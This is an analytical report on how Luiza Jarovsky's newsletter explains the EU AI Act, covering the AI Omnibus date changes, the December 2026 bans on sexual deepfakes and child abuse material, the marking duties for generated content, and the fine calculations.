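# Luiza Jarovsky's explainers on the EU AI Act

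## Who Luiza Jarovsky is and what the AI Act requires

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer who writes Luiza's Newsletter, a Substack publication on AI law and governance. Jarovsky also co-founded the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, a business that trains professionals in the same field. The newsletter regularly covers the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act has more than a hundred articles, its duties start on different dates, and the EU amended it in 2026 before some of its main parts applied. Companies that must comply have good reason to want a shorter account, such as Jarovsky's explainers.

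### Jarovsky's background and newsletter

Jarovsky came to AI from privacy law. Tel Aviv University's profile *Luiza Jarovsky*, written while Jarovsky was a doctoral student there, lists a law degree from the University of São Paulo, a master's degree from Tel Aviv and six years as a lawyer in São Paulo, mainly for startups. Jarovsky's doctoral research concerned privacy, fairness in data protection and "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Jarovsky now signs the newsletter with "PhD".

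The newsletter also moved from privacy to AI. It used to be called The Privacy Whisperer, and the web address of Jarovsky's podcast feed still contains that name. In April 2024, when the Act was close to final adoption, Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri on the AI Act on Luiza's Live Talks* (2024) described Jarovsky, who moderated the talk, as chief executive of a company called Implement Privacy. The guests were Malgieri, a law professor at Leiden; Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had followed the negotiations throughout; and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who had developed a website for navigating the text. Jarovsky's episode notes, in *AI Act*, promised a discussion of the law's "most problematic issues" for fundamental rights, its "wins" and why it was a "game changer".

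Jarovsky openly supports rules for AI. The newsletter's self-description, which the directory Newsletterly reproduces under *Luiza's Newsletter*, mentions being "obsessed" with proper governance of AI and with keeping humans "at the center of AI policies and laws". It also lists about twenty harms, from bias and surveillance to unemployment.

The newsletter grew from more than 20,000 subscribers in spring 2024 to over 92,000 by June 2026, according to Reletter, another newsletter directory. These are Jarovsky's own counts, and they include people who pay nothing. It is hard to tell how many pay. An older listing, Sidestack's *Luiza's Newsletter*, gave 41,000 subscribers in total and only a lower bound, "100+", for those who paid. At that time everyone received a free weekly issue, and subscribers who paid $12 a month or $115 a year also got a second weekly edition with Jarovsky's own analysis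 of compliance questions. The newsletter still has both free and paid editions. The 96th edition came out in spring 2024 and the 352nd on 2 December 2026, an average of nearly two a week.

What is known about Jarovsky's readers comes mainly from one observer's impression. In *Luiza Jarovsky just endorsed IABIED. This is actually significant*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Jarovsky's recommendation of a book on AI risk, Katalina Hernandez described them as mostly data and technology lawyers who sit in on corporate decisions about deploying AI. Jarovsky's writing fits that description. The December 2026 edition, Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), opens with a few lines on what "everybody should know". It then addresses lawyers and compliance staff, with long quotations from the Act (key words in bold) and links to official guidance.

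The same edition ends with an advertisement for the 34th cohort of Jarovsky's AI Governance Leadership Program. The academy had counted more than 1,400 participants by mid-2026. The explainers are therefore also marketing for a course, and a reader who has just learned of a new duty and a large fine is a likely customer. This gives Jarovsky a commercial reason to stress deadlines and penalties, though it does not make the explanations wrong. Deadlines and penalties are also the easiest details to check.

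### The outline of the AI Act

Most introductions to the Act begin with a risk pyramid. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, with the strictest rules for the highest level.

The top level consists of the prohibited practices in Article 5. The Commission counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
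- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public spaces
- generating non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, which the EU added in 2026

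Article 5 covers the last item in two separate points, so a count of ten bans is also correct. Short lists like this leave out conditions that can decide a real case, such as the exception for medical and safety purposes in the ban on emotion recognition.

The next category is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only under strict duties. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that fall into this category, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A company that develops a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation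 and run a quality management system. The system must also go through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, though the company must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

Article 50 sets out transparency duties for the third level. People who talk to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. Generative AI systems must mark their output in a way that software can detect, for example with a watermark. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose that the content is artificial. Most other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level and have almost no specific duties.

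The pyramid is a teaching aid, and a system can fall into more than one of its risk levels. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk and also has to make clear that it is a chatbot.

It also leaves out general-purpose AI models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks and usually reach the public inside a product. The Act treats a chat application, for example, as an AI system, separate from the language model inside it. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them and reduce their risks. The Commission alone supervises compliance with these model rules, through its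 AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

Nearly every duty in the Act also depends on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The firm must prepare the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. The bank has fewer duties, which concern how it uses the tool and who oversees it. But if the bank puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the bank the provider. An explainer that tells "companies" what to do without separating the two roles can lead readers to take on duties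 that aren't theirs.

### The dates, and how the AI Omnibus moved them

The original Act was to take effect in stages from August 2024 to August 2027. But the technical standards that companies were to use to show that their high-risk systems comply were late, and so were the national supervisory authorities. On 19 November 2025, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, the Commission presented a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus.

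On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted its first amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI, as its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The legal site Mondaq reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the regulated products in Annex I. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules for Annex III would otherwise have started six days later.

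Until 27 July 2026, the legal date for those rules was 2 August 2026, however likely a delay seemed. An edition from 2024 or 2025 that gives the old date was correct when Jarovsky wrote it but is now out of date.

Four of the main dates moved, and the bans of December 2026 are new:

| Date now | What starts or ends | Date before the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Unchanged |
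| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy duty | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission enforcement against model providers | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material | None: new bans |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the grace period for marking, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 (no grace period) |
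| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I | 2 August 2027 |

The new dates come from the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The old dates for the high-risk rules and the sandboxes come from an earlier version of that timeline.

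Some of these rows are easy to misread. Model providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year because the original Article 113 delayed the article on those fines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces that text in *Article 113*. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, confirms that the Omnibus did not change this deadline. The four extra months for marking applied only to generative systems already on the market, so a system released in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day.

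Similarly, a high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed the content of some duties whose dates it kept the same, most clearly the duty on AI literacy. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger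 health or safety. It moved machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law. It also added new bans to the Act, and Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the Omnibus, led the push for them, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

### Five questions for an explainer

A law built like this gives a summary several places to go wrong, and five questions cover most of them.

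1. Does the explainer name the right duty-holder? Provider and deployer often face different rules on the same subject, and the new bans set a separate test for each.
2. Does it give the conditions and exceptions? "The EU bans emotion recognition" is false for most settings and true for workplaces and schools, with exceptions even there.
3. Is the date right? The fair test for an old edition is the law on the day it appeared. Whether a reader can still rely on it is a separate matter.
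4. Is the fine right? The maximum depends on which rule a company breaks and on how large the company is.
5. Does it keep law apart from guidance and opinion? The articles of the Act bind. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, help to interpret them but create no duties of their own. Commission guidelines give the Commission's reading, which a court may reject, and codes of practice are voluntary. Jarovsky's own view of what a company should do has no legal force, however sensible the advice.

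## How Jarovsky explains the Act as a whole

In spring 2024, while the EU was finishing the Act, Jarovsky wrote short news posts about it, moderated a recorded discussion and sold a series of editions called the EU AI Act Lab. All of this came before any of the Act's duties applied. This material shows how Jarovsky introduced the law to readers, but not how Jarovsky later explained the bans, AI literacy or the rules for general-purpose models.

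### News posts from 2024

Swipe Insight, a site that condenses posts by selected writers, summarizes nine of Jarovsky's posts from this period. Two are about the Act. The others cover topics including complaints against Google and Meta, an artists' copyright lawsuit, and a US Senate roadmap for AI policy. The summaries are in the site's own words, so any errors in them may not be Jarovsky's.

Jarovsky's item on the Act's approval wrongly names the European Council as the body that approved it. *The EU AI Act*, by the think tank CFG, correctly names the Council of the European Union, which approved the final text on 21 May 2024. The Council of the EU consists of national ministers and passes laws together with Parliament, while the European Council consists mainly of heads of state or government and passes no laws. The mistake makes no difference to a company preparing to comply.

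The same summary correctly describes the Act as approved but not yet enforceable. Its headline also mentions an outline of the compliance stages. In May 2024 such an outline could only give deadlines in months, because under Article 113 the periods ran from the Act's entry into force, and the EU had not yet published the text. The period was 24 months for the high-risk uses in Annex III. That figure was correct in 2024, but the AI Omnibus has since made it out of date. Jarovsky's edition of 2 December 2026 uses the amended law only for the new bans and the marking duty, and does not give the new deadlines for high-risk systems.

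The other item covers the planned structure of the Commission's AI Office from 16 June 2024 (five units and two advisers) and its planned staff of more than 140. This is news about an institution and describes no action for companies to take. Neither summary mentions providers' or deployers' duties, exceptions or fines, so only the question about dates, out of the five, really applies.

### The recorded discussion and the EU AI Act Lab

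Jarovsky aimed her discussion with Luca Bertuzzi, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Risto Uuk more directly at people with compliance work to do. In her episode notes, she promises "next steps and recommendations for privacy and compliance professionals", after a look back at the difficult last months of the negotiations. She also lists transparency, explainability and fundamental rights impact assessments as topics, along with why they matter.

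The impact assessments were a good choice for that audience because privacy lawyers already knew a similar exercise from EU data protection law. Article 27 of the Act as adopted requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to work out, before first use, whom the system could harm and what they will do if it does. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Deployers can build on an assessment they have already made under data protection law.

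The duty to do an assessment depends on a company's role. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI must do one, but the firm that sold it the software does not have to unless it also uses the system in one of these ways. "Transparency" needs more care because the Act uses the word for duties of different parties. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers usable instructions, whereas Article 50 is mostly about what the public is told. The episode notes list topics without specifying who has these duties. Because the assessments belong to the high-risk rules, their start date for Annex III uses has moved to December 2027.

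The EU AI Act Lab was for paying subscribers. Reletter lists four recent posts from around the newsletter's 96th edition, and three carry the Lab's label, so the Act made up much of what Jarovsky was selling at that point. A later listing on Sidestack, from when the newsletter had about twice as many subscribers, calls the paid edition the "AI Governance Professional Edition" and does not mention the Lab. The new name is broader, but it doesn't show how much of the content still concerned the Act.

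Even an accurate explanation of the original bans from spring 2024 lacks an important source, the guidelines on prohibited practices that the Commission published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Federal Network Agency notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case still needs its own assessment. But they are the obvious place to check whether a borderline system is banned, and they have been available in all the EU's official languages since July 2025. A company that relies on older notes should read the guidelines alongside the amended Article 5.

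### Where explanation becomes advocacy

Jarovsky's opinions are clearest in the framing of the 2024 discussion. The episode notes praise the Act, and the only criticism they announce concerns fundamental rights. They do not mention cost to companies or lost innovation, and none of the three guests represented the businesses that would have to comply. This is reasonable for a discussion about rights, but listeners would need to look elsewhere for the argument that the Act is too demanding.

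Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus did not fix this, in Raposo's view, because its changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. This is a serious objection to treating the Act as a success that only needs stronger protections. If the duties are too heavy, companies will face the same burden in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026. "Cosmetic" fairly describes the changes to most of the high-risk duties, which the Omnibus largely postponed. It fits the AI literacy duty less well, since the Omnibus made that duty easier to meet.

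According to Reletter, two of Jarovsky's April 2026 editions have subtitles that state opinions. One describes China's approach to AI ethics as "more comprehensive, structured, and pragmatic" than those of the United States and the EU. That comparison could mislead a compliance reader, because the AI Act mainly regulates products and their uses. A country can have a more developed ethics review system without stricter rules on what companies may sell.

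The other subtitle concerns Japan, which had amended its privacy law to encourage AI development. Jarovsky warns there that undoing digital rights may lead to a wider erosion of fundamental rights. Several European civil-society organisations make a similar argument about the AI Omnibus in a joint analysis presented in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They argue that the EU should not have reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had started to apply. They wanted the Commission to provide guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely standards instead. Jarovsky's warning is about privacy law, however, so it is weak evidence of her view of the Omnibus.

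The European Parliament defended the Omnibus as a way to help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. The late technical standards were a real problem, and the dispute is about who should bear the consequences of the delay. Enforcing the rules on time would have required companies to prove compliance without the promised standards. Postponing the rules makes people screened by AI for jobs or loans wait another sixteen months for the Act's high-risk protections.

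## The edition of 2 December 2026 on sexual deepfakes and marking AI content

On 2 December 2026 the AI Act's new bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect, and the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended. Jarovsky published edition #352 the same day. This edition is detailed enough for all five questions, unlike the news posts from 2024.

### The opening summary

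According to the summary, AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent "are now banned", as are systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The summary also states that providers of generative AI systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output in a machine-readable format. The maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3%.

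The first point is too broad. Taken literally, it means the Act bans any image generator that can be made to produce a nude picture of a real person. The Act bans far fewer systems, because Article 5(1a) sets conditions for providers and deployers. Jarovsky quotes those conditions in full further down, in the part for lawyers and compliance staff, so readers who stop at "What everybody should know" will miss them.

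Official summaries have the same problem. The European Commission's overview page lists the new ban without any conditions, and its news item for the day, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, introduces the ban just as briefly. But a short text can include the main condition. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains in its second sentence that providers need adequate technical safeguards.

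The summary also states the "whichever is higher" rule for fines without saying that it doesn't apply to small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would think it could be fined €35 million, which is 25 times its real maximum. Jarovsky corrects this at the end of the edition, just before the advertisement.

### What the bans cover

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It must also cover the AI generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-altered version of it.

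The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explain the ban's limits. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so an absurd background does not make a picture lawful. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Clothes try-on apps and medical simulations may continue if they expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent. Doctors may also use such systems in an emergency when a patient cannot consent.

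Article 5(1)(bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as an existing EU directive defines it. The ban applies regardless of consent and whether or not the child is identifiable. The only exception is where national law recognises a "without right" defence, a phrase Jarovsky quotes without explaining. The European Parliament and Council give two examples in recital 13: authorities that need such material for criminal investigations, and testers who check whether an AI system complies with the ban. The second example matters to AI companies that test their own safeguards. Because the defence depends on national law, they should check it in each country where they test.

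A provider can break either ban by selling a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, such as a "nudify" app. A provider can also break it by selling a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

Suppose a firm sells a photo editor for holiday pictures. If customers can upload a colleague's photo, type an ordinary instruction and reliably get a nude version, and the firm has no safeguards against this, the ban applies even though the firm never intended such use. If the firm has strong filters and quickly fixes reported workarounds, a single failure should not make the editor illegal.

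This second route is the important one for general-purpose products. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, were able to generate thousands of nude images earlier in the year, some of them of minors. Grok is a general assistant, so a case like this would probably depend on the quality of its safeguards.

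In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council suggest safeguards such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself, which is binding while the recital is not, is stricter and refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Companies and authorities may well disagree about the difference.

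Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that retouches product photos with the unsafe editor does not breach Article 5, even if the editor's provider does. Nor does a deployer breach it by producing such material accidentally.

Jarovsky handles this difference well, adding notes in square brackets to show which conditions apply to providers and which to deployers. But the edition does not define a deployer, and the definition matters here because someone who makes a nude deepfake of a classmate at home for private reasons is not one. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, confirms that the Act does not cover people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Such conduct may still be a crime under other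 laws. The edition could have mentioned this, since it opens with what "everybody should know".

Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture is therefore not "manipulation" under the ban. The ban covers an edit that exposes more, even if the original was already intimate. Jarovsky correctly notes that the exemption does not apply to child sexual abuse material.

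The edition's quotations of these provisions match the official text, apart from American spelling, a missing hyphen, and the bold type and notes that Jarovsky added. Jarovsky also recommends reading recitals 10 to 16, which is good advice because they contain most of the examples a company needs.

The edition doesn't mention the consultation on draft guidelines for the new bans, which the Commission opened on 2 December and which runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Jarovsky may have finished the edition before the announcement. A provider unsure about its safeguards should read the draft, and has a few weeks to ask for clearer rules.

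### The marking duty

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. This qualification limits how well the marking has to work, but does not allow a provider to skip marking because it is inconvenient.

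The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. Correcting the spelling in a customer's letter would probably count as standard editing, but writing the letter would not. Uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The AI Omnibus did not change Article 50(2), and Jarovsky's quotation of it agrees with the European Commission's close paraphrase.

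The edition's heading for this part, "Watermarking Obligations", is narrower than the law. Besides watermarks, Recital 133 of the Act also mentions metadata, cryptographic proof of where content came from, and digital fingerprints. A company that reads only the heading might think it has to buy a watermarking tool. The fault is small, because "watermarking" is common shorthand and Jarovsky uses the correct term, "machine-readable format", in bold in both the summary and the quotation.

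The date is correct but could confuse some readers. The summary states the duty only for systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, because their grace period ended on 2 December 2026. Newer systems never had a grace period, but Jarovsky does not say so directly, and a company that launched an image generator in October could wrongly conclude that it is exempt. The quotation from Article 50(2), which has no such cut-off date, should correct that impression.

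The edition also leaves out the other duties in Article 50, including those on chatbots and deepfakes. Others require deployers to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and to label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since August, so they were not news in December. Still, a company that publishes AI images could assume that the provider's invisible mark is enough. The European Commission explicitly rejects this and says that people must be able to recognise the deployer's label without a special tool.

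The ban does not cover a realistic sexual deepfake made with the person's full consent, but the provider of the AI system must still mark it, and a professional deployer must generally label it. Jarovsky does not make this connection between the edition's two subjects. Readers can find the labelling rules in the Commission's questions and answers, which the edition links to and describes as covering Article 50 and not just watermarking.

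That link is one of four official resources in the edition. The others are the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, the Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and a set of three technical studies. The Commission's page *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, last updated on 5 November, offers the guidelines in several languages.

Jarovsky separates the law from the guidance by quoting the articles and listing the resources. The edition contains almost no opinion. It does not mention that the guidelines are not binding or that the code is voluntary, so a newcomer could take "official" to mean compulsory. The code still matters in practice. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed it by early August. Companies that do not sign must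 show in another way that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

### Working out the fines

The maximum fine depends on the rule and the size of the company. For large companies, it is the higher of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is the lower of the two. For small mid-caps, which have outgrown the SME category but are not yet large, it is the lower figure for breaking the marking rules and the higher one for breaking the bans.

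Jarovsky states this last rule correctly, though it is easy to get wrong. The AI Omnibus added Article 99(6a), which gives small mid-caps the lower maximum only for fines under paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 99, so not for fines for prohibited practices, which are in paragraph 3.

Three invented firms show the effect:

| Firm | Annual turnover | Maximum fine for breaking a ban | Maximum fine for failing to mark |
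|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | €1 billion | €70 million (7%, which is higher than €35 million) | €30 million (3%, which is higher than €15 million) |
| Small firm | €20 million | €1.4 million (7%, which is lower than €35 million) | €0.6 million (3%, which is lower than €15 million) |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million (higher than 7%, or €7 million) | €3 million (3%, which is lower than €15 million) |

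The small mid-cap is worst off under the bans, where its maximum fine equals 35% of its turnover. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks at most €3.5 million, but the same company would risk up to €35 million once it no longer counted as an SME. The edition does not define either category. Roughly, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million, and a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. A company can qualify on its balance sheet instead of its turnover.

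All these figures are upper limits. Authorities must keep penalties proportionate and consider whether a small company can survive them. Jarovsky mentions only the fines, but the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company under its supervision that ignores an order to comply. That would be about €137,000 a day for the large firm in the table. The Office can also take a system off the market, which may hurt a company more than a fine.

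### Who enforces the rules

The edition does not identify which authority enforces the bans or the marking duty. A company needs this information to know who might investigate it and whom it can ask for advice.

National market surveillance authorities handle most of the supervision. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or group of companies makes both the model and the system, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

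Two companies can therefore answer to different authorities over the same product. The AI Office supervises an AI company that offers a chatbot running on its own model, while a bank that uses the chatbot normally answers to its national authority. National authorities also supervise a small nudify app that runs on someone else's model, unless the app is part of a very large platform.

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times. Companies in those countries must still comply. Jarovsky correctly gives the start of the ban as 2 December, while the newspaper put it on Tuesday 1 December.

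### Two other free guides to marking

The European Commission's questions and answers are the best of the three guides for deciding whether the marking duty applies. They list outputs that fall outside it, including source code, very short sequences of characters, and data that machines exchange without any human seeing it. They also mention a narrow exemption for some business-to-business and industrial uses. A software company whose AI tool only writes code could quickly learn there that the duty doesn't cover its output, which it couldn't tell from Jarovsky's edition because Article 50(2) refers simply to "text".

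The Commission's page is less useful on fines, because it mentions only that authorities can take proportionality into account for SMEs and small mid-caps, while Jarovsky gives the rule for each size of company. In one place, the page also wrongly cites Article 50(2) for the chatbot duty, which is in Article 50(1). Jarovsky quotes the text in full, so a lawyer can check the exact wording without opening the Act.

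*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) is better on what marking looks like in practice. Uuk, a guest in Jarovsky's 2024 discussion, writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute and mostly summarises other people's reports with links. The August issue covers the text watermark that Anthropic announced for its future models. The watermark slightly changes which words the model chooses, so a detector can estimate how likely it is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to write a text. It adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user.

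Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice, has replied to critics who argue that steering a model's word choice must make its writing worse. She says quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Bontcheva is defending her own code, but a company can ask its AI supplier about this specific figure, especially if its product writes short replies to customers. Neither Jarovsky nor the Commission's page mentions the threshold.

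Uuk also explains that AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves, must follow the transparency rules if they interact with people or generate content. The newsletter's items on marking give 2 August as the start of the duty and leave out the grace period. A company with an older system could have read them in August and believed it was already breaking the law.
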